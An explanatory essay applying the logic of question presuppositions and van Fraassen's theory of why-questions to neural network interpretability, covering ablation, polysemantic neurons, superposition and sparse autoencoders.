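# False presuppositions in questions asked of neural network internals

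## What does a question presuppose, and when should it be rejected?

A researcher might ask which neuron in a neural network represents Paris. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Those numbers come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's design, so nobody can look up what a given part of the network is for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have to find out by experiment.

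Researchers' questions about the internals of a neural network usually take something for granted. Asking which neuron represents Paris assumes that some neuron does, and asking where a network stores a fact assumes that the fact has a location. If the network is organised differently, a researcher can spend years, even with good instruments, searching for an answer that does not exist. Logicians call such an assumption a presupposition, and since the late 1950s they have worked out fairly precisely what a question presupposes and how to reply when the presupposition is false.

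### The parts of a network

A language model uses a series of layers to assign a probability to every word that might come next in a text. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. If x is the list before a layer and F(x) is what the layer computes, the next layer receives x + F(x). The final list determines the probabilities of the next word.

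The layers contain neurons, which are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs of the whole program. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is its activation, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), a single number that changes with the input. The weights are fixed after training. A second set of weights determines how much the activation adds to each entry of the running sum.

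Researchers have two basic ways of interfering with a network while it runs, ablation and patching. Suppose the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In an ablation, a researcher replaces one activation with zero, its average over many texts or some other neutral value, and checks whether the model still gives "Paris" the highest probability. In patching, the researcher also runs the model on a second text, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it continues with "Rome", and copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

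Neither experiment alone shows what an activation represents, because both only test whether it affects the output. A neuron that is necessary for every sentence about a building would also affect the output for the Eiffel Tower sentence, but that wouldn't be a reason to call it the Paris neuron.

### Direct answers and presuppositions

The standard vocabulary comes largely from the logician Nuel Belnap, who set it out with Thomas Steel in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976). They describe a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question" (quoted by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen in *Questions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A direct answer can be false. "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers to the question of who was President of the USA in 1978, but only the first is true.

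Belnap and Steel hold that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, follows Belnap but defines a presupposition as any proposition that all the question's direct answers imply. The two definitions agree because an answer implies a statement exactly when the answer cannot be true unless the statement is.

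A corrective answer denies something the question presupposes. For example, someone asked "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" might reply that the meeting never took place. Most theorists do not count this as a direct answer, since it is neither "yes" nor "no". It is still the right reply if there was no meeting, because both direct answers would then be false.

Leaving a false presupposition uncorrected also causes a problem, because answering the question directly accepts the presupposition. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a university teaching page, gives the example of a parent who asks a child, "Where did you hide the cookies you stole?" Nobody has asserted that the child stole anything, but if the child names a hiding place, the theft becomes common ground between them. In research, similarly, a person who answers "neuron 4,012" to the question about Paris has reported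 a finding about that neuron and has also agreed, perhaps without noticing, that the network has a Paris neuron.

### A network with three neurons

Take a layer with only three neurons, and suppose for now that everyone agrees what "represents Paris" means. Each neuron either represents Paris or does not, which makes eight possible situations. On its most natural reading, "which neuron represents Paris?" has three direct answers:

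- Neuron 1 represents Paris, and neurons 2 and 3 do not.
- Neuron 2 represents Paris, and neurons 1 and 3 do not.
- Neuron 3 represents Paris, and neurons 1 and 2 do not.

All three direct answers imply that exactly one neuron represents Paris, so the question presupposes this. The presupposition is true in three of the eight situations. In the other five, the question has no true direct answer, and an informed person would have to correct the question. No neuron represents Paris in one of those five, and several do in the other four: neurons 1 and 2, neurons 1 and 3, neurons 2 and 3, or all of them.

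There is a more informative way of saying that no neuron does, which is to say that a pattern across the neurons does. Imagine that the three neurons are simply on or off, and that they behave like this:

| The text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | on | on | off |
| chess | on | off | on |
| copper | off | on | on |

The layer distinguishes Paris from chess and copper, because the three neurons together show which subject the text is about. Neurons 1 and 2 are both on for Paris, but neuron 1 is also on for chess and neuron 2 is also on for copper (researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic). Neuron 3 is off for Paris. A researcher who ablates neuron 1 and finds that the model does worse on Paris has learned that neuron 1 contributes, but it would be a mistake to report this as the answer to "which neuron?".

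The presupposition is more harmful when a researcher works by elimination. Van Fraassen gives the example of a woman who is asked whether she wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, and who replies that she did not wear the white one. Strictly, this leaves open whether she wore the black one, since she may have worn no hat. But a questioner who presupposes that she wore one of the two will conclude that she wore the black one. Van Fraassen calls her reply a relatively complete answer, meaning that it implies a direct answer when combined with the presupposition. Similarly, a researcher might correctly establish that neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2 represents Paris by itself. If the researcher also presupposes that exactly one of the three neurons does, it follows that neuron 3 represents Paris. The experiments are sound and the reasoning is valid, but neuron 3 is the worst of the three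 candidates, since it is the only one in the table that stays off when the text is about Paris.

Logic alone cannot show that "Which neuron represents Paris?" has a false presupposition, though it can rule out some other questions. Van Fraassen calls a question foolish if none of its direct answers could possibly be true, and dumb if it has no direct answers at all, as when someone asks for three distinct primes among the numbers 3 and 5. The Paris question is neither, because a programmer could build a network by hand with one neuron for each city, and the question would have a true answer for that network. Only experiments can show whether it has one for a trained network.

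### "Which" questions that accept several answers

Some questions that begin with "which" or "where" presuppose that there is exactly one thing to find, but others don't. In Xiang's *Uniqueness, Mention-Some, and Mention-All*, "Which boy came?" presupposes that exactly one boy came. "Where can we get gas?" doesn't presuppose that there is exactly one gas station, so a helpful person may name the nearest or list them all.

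In an influential explanation of the first case, the linguist Veneeta Dayal proposes that a question needs a single true answer that implies all the other true ones. With a singular noun such as "boy", each answer names one boy. If Alex and Ben both came, "Alex came" and "Ben came" are both true but neither implies the other, so the question has no answer of the kind it needs. Xiang (2021), in *Relativized Exhaustivity*, points out that this account has trouble with questions like the one about gas, where the speaker is content with one of several options. Xiang observes that these questions typically contain "can" and serve somebody's goal. A student who asks "Who can I ask to sign this document?" because she needs a signature today needs only one name. If the reply is meant to teach her the regulations, it should include everyone who may sign.

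Questions about networks vary in the same way. An engineer who asks "Where can I intervene to stop the model from saying Paris?" may be happy with any one place that works, while an auditor who wants to be sure no route to "Paris" remains needs the complete list. Neither presupposes that there is only one such place.

Some researchers who ask "which neuron represents Paris?" may likewise mean only "name one that does". In the three-neuron layer, the direct answers are then "neuron 1 does", "neuron 2 does" and "neuron 3 does", and none of them says anything about the other neurons. The question then presupposes only that at least one neuron represents Paris, which holds in seven of the eight situations, rather than that exactly one does, which holds in three. "None does" and "only a pattern across them does" are still corrections, but "several do" no longer is. So it is worth finding out which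 reading the researcher meant before rejecting the question, because evidence that five neurons represent Paris would refute only the stricter presupposition.

### Why-questions

Much of interpretability is about why a model does what it does, and why-questions presuppose more than their grammar shows. Van Fraassen built a whole theory of explanation on them. An explanation, he argues, is an answer to a why-question, and the words "why is it the case that P?" can express many different questions depending on who is asking and what they already accept. He takes three things to fix the question:

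- the topic, P, which is the statement the speaker wants a reason for;
- the contrast class, X, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the relevance relation, R, which determines what kind of reason counts.

Changing the contrast class changes the question even when the topic stays the same. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed at all. Miller applies the point to a program that classifies pictures of animals. The beak and feathers help explain why the program called a picture a crow, but not why it chose crow rather than magpie, since magpies have them too. A good answer to the second question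 would mention the magpie's white colouring.

The relevance relation also varies with context. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" can get the reply that the heart pumps it or the reply that it has to bring oxygen to every part. Both are true, but they suit different requests, one for a mechanism and the other for a function. (Critics have objected that van Fraassen puts too few limits on what may serve as a relevance relation.)

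With these parts in place van Fraassen can say what a direct answer looks like: "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A." It claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true, where A is a proposition that bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. From this the presuppositions follow by the general definition. A why-question presupposes

1. that its topic is true;
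2. that no other member of its contrast class is true;
3. that at least one proposition of the relevant kind is true.

Someone might ask about the Eiffel Tower sentence, "Why does the model say Paris rather than Rome?", and accept only facts about single neurons as reasons. The topic is that the model says Paris. The contrast class contains the topic and the statement that the model says Rome. The relevance relation admits a proposition only if it is about one neuron and ablating that neuron alone would have made the model say Rome.

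The first two presuppositions can be false, but a researcher can check them by running the model and looking at the output. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 52 per cent and Rome 47, and the researcher draws words at random according to those probabilities. The model will then produce Paris on some runs and Rome on others, so the researcher needs to ask instead why Paris is more probable. Such corrections are small and require no knowledge of the inside of the network.

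The third presupposition is the one that may be false. Suppose that the model chooses the word with the higher score, and that twenty neurons each add 0.5 to Paris's lead over Rome while nothing else affects it. Paris then leads by 10. Ablating any one of the twenty still leaves Paris ahead by 9.5. The topic is true and the alternative is false, but no fact about a single neuron makes the difference, so the question as asked has no true direct answer. The correction is that the twenty neurons are responsible together, and no single neuron is. If the researcher accepts facts about groups of neurons as reasons, the same words express a question that has a true answer.

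The researcher could also rescue the question by loosening the relevance relation in the other direction, so that any fact about any neuron's activation counts. The third presupposition would then always be true, because every neuron has some activation. But it would be uninformative, since "because neuron 9 had an activation of 0.3" would be a direct answer whatever neuron 9 does. A why-question about single neurons is interesting only if its answer must cite a neuron that matters, and the presupposition can then be false because there may be no such neuron.

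Patching has a built-in contrast class. When a researcher copies activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, the experiment helps identify which activations make the model answer "Paris" rather than "Rome". Activations that lead the model to name some city are the same in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. If the second text were one that the model continues with "beautiful" instead of "Rome", different activations would matter. Miller distinguishes asking why something happened instead of an imagined alternative from asking why it happened in one case while something else happened in another. Patching between two texts addresses the second kind of question, because both outputs are real.

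Even a question whose presuppositions are all true can receive a poor answer. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over its rivals, and how it compares with other possible answers. By the second test, a reason can favour the topic even while lowering its probability. Suppose that the model gives Paris and Rome 40 per cent each with some neuron ablated, and gives Paris 35 per cent and Rome 1 per cent with the neuron active. The neuron makes Paris slightly less likely, but it is still an excellent reason why the model says Paris rather than Rome.

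For the third test, van Fraassen uses a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although the rates within each department were about the same. Women had tended to apply to departments that admitted few of their applicants. If Janet was rejected by one of those departments, her choice of department is a better answer to why she was rejected than her sex is, because her sex makes no further difference to the odds once the department is known. Similarly, a neuron that is usually active when the model outputs "Paris" may vary along with whatever produces the output and add nothing to the explanation once that cause is known.

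### When a why-question arises

For most questions, logicians have treated "the question arises" and "all its presuppositions are true" as the same thing. Van Fraassen separates them for why-questions, because people judge a why-question by the theory and information they already accept (K), not by the whole truth. The first two presuppositions, that the topic is true and that its rivals are not, form what he calls the central presupposition. A why-question arises in a context if K implies its central presupposition and contradicts none of its presuppositions.

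To pass this test, K must positively support the claim that the model says Paris and not Rome, but it need only not rule out the claim that some single neuron makes the difference. Van Fraassen's reason for the weaker requirement is that we may well be unable to determine from K which of the possible answers is true, and the question obviously still arises when we can't. Otherwise, nobody could ask a why-question before knowing a good part of the answer.

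A question can therefore arise and still have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with paresis, a disease that strikes some people with untreated syphilis. Suppose that it strikes them purely by chance, and that of ten people with untreated syphilis only John develops it. If we ask why John developed paresis in contrast to the other nine, the central presupposition holds, because he did and they did not, but the question has no answer because nothing favoured him. If we ask why John developed it in contrast to Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, the answer is that he had syphilis and they did not. The two questions share a topic and ask for the same kind of reason, but they have different contrast classes, which makes the third presupposition false for the first question and true for the second.

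Whether the question about Paris and Rome arises could change as K changes. At first, nobody has tested individual neurons, so K contains nothing about them and the question arises. In the twenty-neuron network it has no true answer even then, but nobody can know that yet. Later, someone tests the neurons and convinces colleagues that none of them makes the difference alone. K now implies that the third presupposition is false, so the question no longer arises, and anyone who still asks it should be corrected.

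The rejection may not be permanent, because K can lose beliefs as well as gain them. Someone may show that the ablations were badly done. For example, the researchers may have replaced activations with zero, a value those neurons never took, and so disturbed the network in ways unrelated to Paris. Or the tests may turn out to have covered too few texts. Once the community withdraws its claim that no single neuron makes the difference, the question arises again. The earlier rejection was still reasonable, given what people had grounds to accept at the time. If a laboratory trains a new network in another way, "why does the model say Paris rather than Rome?" is strictly a new question in the same words, and evidence about the old network may not carry over to it.

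Philosophers have meant different things by saying that a question does not arise. According to Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb's *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, R. G. Collingwood said this of questions whose presuppositions the people concerned do not make, while Wilfrid Sellars said it of questions whose presuppositions are false. Willard-Kyle and colleagues defend a stricter test than van Fraassen's, on which it is rational to wonder about a question only if your background information establishes that it has a true direct answer and does not already supply one. In the version they prefer, your background information is what you know, and it establishes whatever follows logically from it.

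One of their examples applies almost unchanged to neural networks. Willow has to read exactly one of *Frankenstein*, *Ulysses* and *Beloved*. Xander knows this, has no idea which she will choose, and wonders whether she will read *Frankenstein* or *Ulysses*. He is neglecting the possibility that she will read *Beloved*, which he has no grounds to exclude. A researcher makes the same mistake by wondering which neuron represents Paris without having excluded the possibility that a pattern across neurons does.

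Read strictly, this test would rule out a lot of ordinary research, since scientists often discover that a question has no answer only by trying to answer it. But a researcher can always ask first whether any single neuron represents Paris. That question doesn't presuppose that such a neuron exists, because "no" is a direct answer to it. Willard-Kyle and colleagues also allow weaker versions of their norm, such as one on which the information only has to make it probable that there is a true answer. Van Fraassen's test seems the better guide to whether a why-question is still open, and theirs seems the better guide to the order in which to ask questions. A research group that spends a year looking for the neuron before spending a week checking whether there is one has the order wrong, even if nothing it knows shows that the neuron doesn't exist.

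A person can also ask a question without believing everything it presupposes. Van Fraassen considers someone who asks why the hydrogen atom emits light only at certain frequencies. The question presupposes that hydrogen atoms exist and emit light in that way. On his view, a scientist can ask it seriously while accepting atomic theory only as a theory that fits what anyone can observe, without believing all that it implies about the unobservable. Researchers who ask what a neuron represents can take the same attitude, but they must still give up the question if the theory they use to frame it stops fitting the experiments.

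### False, hard and vague questions

Failing to answer a question is weak evidence that its presupposition is false, because the question may just be hard. A large model has millions of neurons, and one of them might represent Paris without anyone having found it. The remedy for a hard question is more searching or better instruments, and rejecting it would be premature.

A question may also be vague. Van Fraassen notes that the same words can express different questions, and that they express a definite question only once the context settles what the direct answers are. If someone holding a basket of apples asks "Which one do you want?", each direct answer picks out an apple in the basket. Context does not settle the meaning of "represents" in this way. It could mean that the neuron is active when, and only when, the text concerns Paris, or that the model stops producing correct statements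 about Paris when someone ablates the neuron. A neuron could pass either test and fail the other. Until the speaker chooses a meaning, there is no definite question to reject, and the sensible reply is to ask what they mean. The presupposition may be true on one meaning and false on the other, so clearing up the vagueness does not guarantee an answer.

Rejecting a question because its presupposition is false requires positive evidence that the presupposition is false. This can look easy to get for a single layer and a single text. If the layer has 10,000 neurons, a researcher can ablate them one at a time, and if the model still outputs "Paris" every time, no neuron in that layer makes the difference by itself. That is enough to reject the why-question above, with its strict relevance relation, for that layer and text.

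Ablating neurons one at a time cannot show that no neuron represents Paris. Suppose that two neurons are each sufficient to make the model say Paris. Ablating either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is still in place. The result would be the same if neither neuron had anything to do with Paris, but the correct answer to "which neuron?" is "both" in the first case and "neither" in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to ablate neurons in pairs, and 10,000 neurons make 49,995,000 pairs.

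## Why did researchers stop asking which neuron represents a concept?

Researchers usually looked for concepts by running the network on many thousands of inputs, sorting the inputs by how strongly each activated a chosen neuron, and looking at the top of the list. They seldom ablated neurons in pairs. If the top ten pictures all showed dogs, they had a candidate for the dog neuron. The method took little work and often gave a clear result. Because it examines one neuron at a time, it also made it easy to assume that a concept has a neuron.

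### The search for single meaningful neurons

The idea that a network might spread a concept over many neurons is older than the search for single neurons that represent concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed concepts distributed across many units. That same year, Hinton also described networks in which single neurons encoded interpretable features (properties of the input or the computation that a network seems to track). In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to have them.

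There was also early evidence that single neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two in the upper layers of networks, where a mixture might be 0.3 times one activation minus 0.8 times another. They found no difference using several methods of analysis, and suggested that the meaning in those layers lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. If so, asking what neuron 12 represents is no more sensible than asking what an arbitrary mixture represents.

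Other studies found that individual neurons did match meaningful concepts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which single neurons matched such concepts more closely than random mixtures of neurons did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable neurons in networks that recognise scenes and networks that generate them. It also acknowledges that its method relies on such neurons emerging during training, so the method works only where the neuron question's presupposition, that some neuron represents the concept, is true.

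In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the most careful case for single neurons. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found neurons that respond to curved lines, each at its own angle. They gave seven kinds of evidence for this reading. Pictures they generated to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph, one curve neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also wrote a replacement by hand, choosing every weight from their understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. They could not rule out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases, but "which neuron detects curves at this angle?" seems to have a true answer in that network.

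### The cat-and-car neuron

The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out a shared property, such as a round shape or a shiny surface, by generating pictures that activate the neuron. The pictures contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so the neuron is polysemantic.

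*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described neurons for which the same procedure kept producing hybrids, including a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. But a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, and both are examples of a single concept, a dog head.

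Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand how layers work together. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and a researcher can't examine them separately.

One layer of the network has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron, because the connections spread the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. So the question "which neuron represents cars?" has a true answer in the earlier layer, but in the next it falsely presupposes that there is such a neuron. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

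### A meaning that changed with the dataset

A neuron can also appear to have one meaning when it does not. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and sorted sentences by the value at that position. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have wrongly concluded that neuron 221 had a single, clear meaning.

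To see how common this was, they showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets taken from the top of a neuron's list, but in only 14 per cent of random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and random mixtures of the 768 numbers produced patterns as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of sets.

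Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of sentences, and BERT places each dataset in its own region of the space of possible lists. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. Third, some people see patterns very readily, and one annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

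Some meanings did hold up across datasets. In any one dataset, for roughly a quarter of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent as the neuron's value rose, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairings had this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

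This is weaker evidence against single neurons than it looks, because the 768 numbers are entries in the model's final list, not activations of hidden units in the strict sense. As the next example will show, there may be no reason to expect such entries to have their own meanings. The warning about method applies much more widely. A list of top examples shows what sets them apart from the rest of the dataset, so changing the dataset can change the answer, much as changing the contrast class can change the answer to a why-question.

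Later researchers tried to guard against the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It takes its examples from a large mixed collection of texts, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of that collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still recur for a neuron whose strongest activations all occur in one kind of text.

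### Three concepts in two neurons

By 2021 there was good evidence that some neurons were polysemantic, but only a suggestion of why. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to show that superposition can happen.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to keep track of three concepts: Paris, chess and copper. Each concept, when present, adds a fixed pair of numbers to the two activations, which in this simple model can be negative:

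- Paris adds 1 to neuron 1 and 0 to neuron 2.
- Chess adds −0.5 to neuron 1 and 0.87 to neuron 2.
- Copper adds −0.5 to neuron 1 and −0.87 to neuron 2.

The three pairs, drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The next part of the network tests for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow, which means multiplying the numbers neuron by neuron and adding the results. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A rectifier then replaces any negative result with zero.

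| The text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Paris readout | Chess readout | Copper readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| copper | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readout is perfect because the rectifier removes the interference of −0.5. Without the rectifier, a text about Paris would also register as −0.5 for both chess and copper. When two concepts are present, each reduces the other's readout to a half. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish the text from one that mentions none of them.

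The three concepts cannot each have their own neuron, because there are only two neurons. Neuron 1 can reasonably be said to represent Paris, since it is positive for Paris and negative for chess and copper. But it has the same value for chess and copper, so only neuron 2 distinguishes them, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other.

Even the answer for Paris depends on how the arrows happen to lie. If all three are turned by 45 degrees, every readout stays the same because the angles between them have not changed. But a text about Paris now gives both neurons an activation of 0.71. Neuron 1 is also positive for copper, at 0.26, and neuron 2 is positive for chess, at 0.26. Neither neuron is now specific to Paris, although nothing that matters to the rest of the network has changed.

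The error superposition causes depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each occurs independently in one text in a hundred, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. Giving Paris and chess a neuron each and ignoring copper would cause an error in every text about copper, or one in a hundred. Superposition's average squared error is about 1/65 as large. If each concept instead occurs in half of all texts, two or more occur together half the time, and superposition is worse. Its average squared error is then 0.56, compared with 0.25 for ignoring copper and always guessing one half for it.

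The same logic applied to the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the rectifier never kept more features than it had numbers to store them in. Larger spaces have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

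In this example, the rectifier acts only on the readout, so nothing distinguishes the two neurons from any other pair of axes, and turning all the arrows together doesn't change the output. The residual stream of a language model is like this. In a hidden layer, however, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They regard this as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, though it does not guarantee that the neuron is.

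"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a layer of 40 neurons trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, every neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, a few neurons began to serve several, and when each feature was present only once in a thousand inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels of rarity, the layer had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have neurons of their own. The question "Which neuron represents this feature?" could therefore have a true answer for one feature and a false presupposition for another in the same layer.

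### Three reasons why a neuron can look polysemantic

Superposition became the best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. The flaw in asking which neuron represents a concept depends on which explanation is right.

If superposition is the cause, the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. The presupposition that each concept has its own neuron is then false, and relabelling the axes cannot make it true. Some concepts may still have their own neuron, as Paris did before the arrows were turned.

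A layer may also have enough neurons for its concepts without representing each concept along a single neuron. Suppose two neurons represent only Paris and chess. Paris adds 0.71 to both, while chess adds −0.71 to neuron 1 and 0.71 to neuron 2. Neuron 2 responds equally to both subjects, so it looks polysemantic. Yet the two arrows are at right angles, so each readout is exactly 1 even when a text is about both. The question wrongly presupposes that the concepts lie along the neurons, when they lie along other axes that a researcher could find by rotating the picture. As Barez and colleagues note, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are no more features than neurons.

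The researcher's description may also be at fault. InceptionV1 has neurons that puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. They respond when one side of a small image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Someone who didn't know this might see one of these neurons respond to fur against sky in one picture and leaves against a wall in another, and call it polysemantic, when it has a single meaning that most people wouldn't think of. Asking which neuron represents fur against sky falsely presupposes that the network treats fur against sky as a concept. There may be nothing wrong with asking about single neurons, provided that the researcher asks about the right concept.

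These explanations call for different experiments. If a neuron has been badly described, a better description should predict its response to new inputs, including ones the researcher makes up. If the concepts are only misaligned with the neurons, it should be possible to read all of them at once without interference. If the layer is in superposition, it should yield more readable concepts than it has neurons, and those concepts should interfere with each other when they occur together. More than one explanation can be true, since a layer in superposition may also contain badly described neurons.

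### From neurons to directions

The two explanations that put concepts somewhere other than on single neurons both suggest asking instead which direction in activation space represents a concept. A direction is an arrow with one entry for each neuron. In the two-neuron layer, no single neuron represents copper, but the arrow with entries −0.5 for neuron 1 and −0.87 for neuron 2 does. A single neuron is the special case in which every entry but one is zero, so the answer to the new question can still be a neuron.

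Researchers already had evidence that directions could represent concepts. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the list of numbers a network uses for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gives roughly the list for "queen". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions, and adds that researchers had often found mixtures of neurons that encode a single feature. The way networks are built is another reason to expect directions. The weighted sum inside a neuron is a dot product, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

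The change in wording was gradual. Olah and colleagues already defined features as directions in 2020, but added that it was often most helpful to talk about neurons. After 2022 the emphasis shifted to directions. Elhage and colleagues had reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, and they wanted a complete list of a model's features, partly in the hope of ruling out harmful behaviour. If every feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. Under superposition, researchers have to find the directions first. To do this they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned features.

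The new question also presupposes that the concept corresponds to a direction and, on the strict reading, to only one. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak hypothesis that directions are the best representation of some concepts, but substantial evidence against the strong hypothesis that they are the best representation of every concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that making an activation larger without changing its direction can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. Directions are also subject to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since random combinations of the entries in BERT's activation vectors produced convincing patterns as often as single entries did.

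Before 2026, most work in the field started from directions, and superposition was the leading explanation of why neurons were hard to read. The evidence against looking for a concept's neuron was less complete than this suggests. The car feature in InceptionV1 showed that some concepts have no neuron of their own in some layers, and the small networks showed how this could happen. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. This evidence refuted the claim that every concept has a neuron, but it did not show, for any particular concept in a large language model, that no neuron represents it. Researchers who reread the early evidence in late 2026 examined that gap.

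## Is there one correct list of features to ask about instead?

Sparse autoencoders let researchers ask which feature represents Paris, rather than which neuron does. The new question also presupposes a lot. An answer such as "feature 812 represents Paris, and no other feature does" implies that the network has a definite list of features. As researchers usually mean it, the answer also implies that each feature is one direction and that the autoencoder has found the list.

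A researcher could make these presuppositions harmless by using "feature" to mean only an item in one autoencoder's output. The list would then exist once the autoencoder was trained. But the answer would describe the autoencoder, and most researchers want to know about the network. For that, they need features that would exist even if nobody had trained an autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

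A sparse autoencoder processes each list of activations from the network under study, x, in four steps:

1. It encodes x. For each learned feature, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, as a neuron does.
2. It keeps few features active. A rectifier sets negative totals to zero, and training pushes most of the totals to zero or below. The results are the feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on.
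3. It rebuilds x. Each learned feature has its own direction, d. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds everything up, with another constant: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.
4. It measures the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first part is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second part is a penalty on the total activation of the features.

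Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights, constants and directions to minimize the average loss, without using a predefined list of concepts.

The layer with two neurons and three concepts shows why the penalty matters. A text about chess gave the two neurons activations of −0.5 and 0.87. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for each of the three arrows. It can rebuild these activations exactly with its chess feature at 1, so its loss is λ. A second autoencoder has four features, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each neuron. To rebuild the activations exactly, it needs one feature at 0.5 and another at 0.87, so its loss is 1.37λ. Both autoencoders have zero reconstruction error, so the first has a lower loss only because the penalty favours features that match the concepts here.

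Researchers choose the penalty weight, λ, and the number of learned features, called the dictionary size. A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each input but makes the reconstruction worse. A larger dictionary can include rarer or more specific features. Barez and colleagues describe a popular variant, TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, with k usually between 32 and 150. They also explain that designers normally fix the length of every direction at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise halve all its activations and double the lengths of its directions, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

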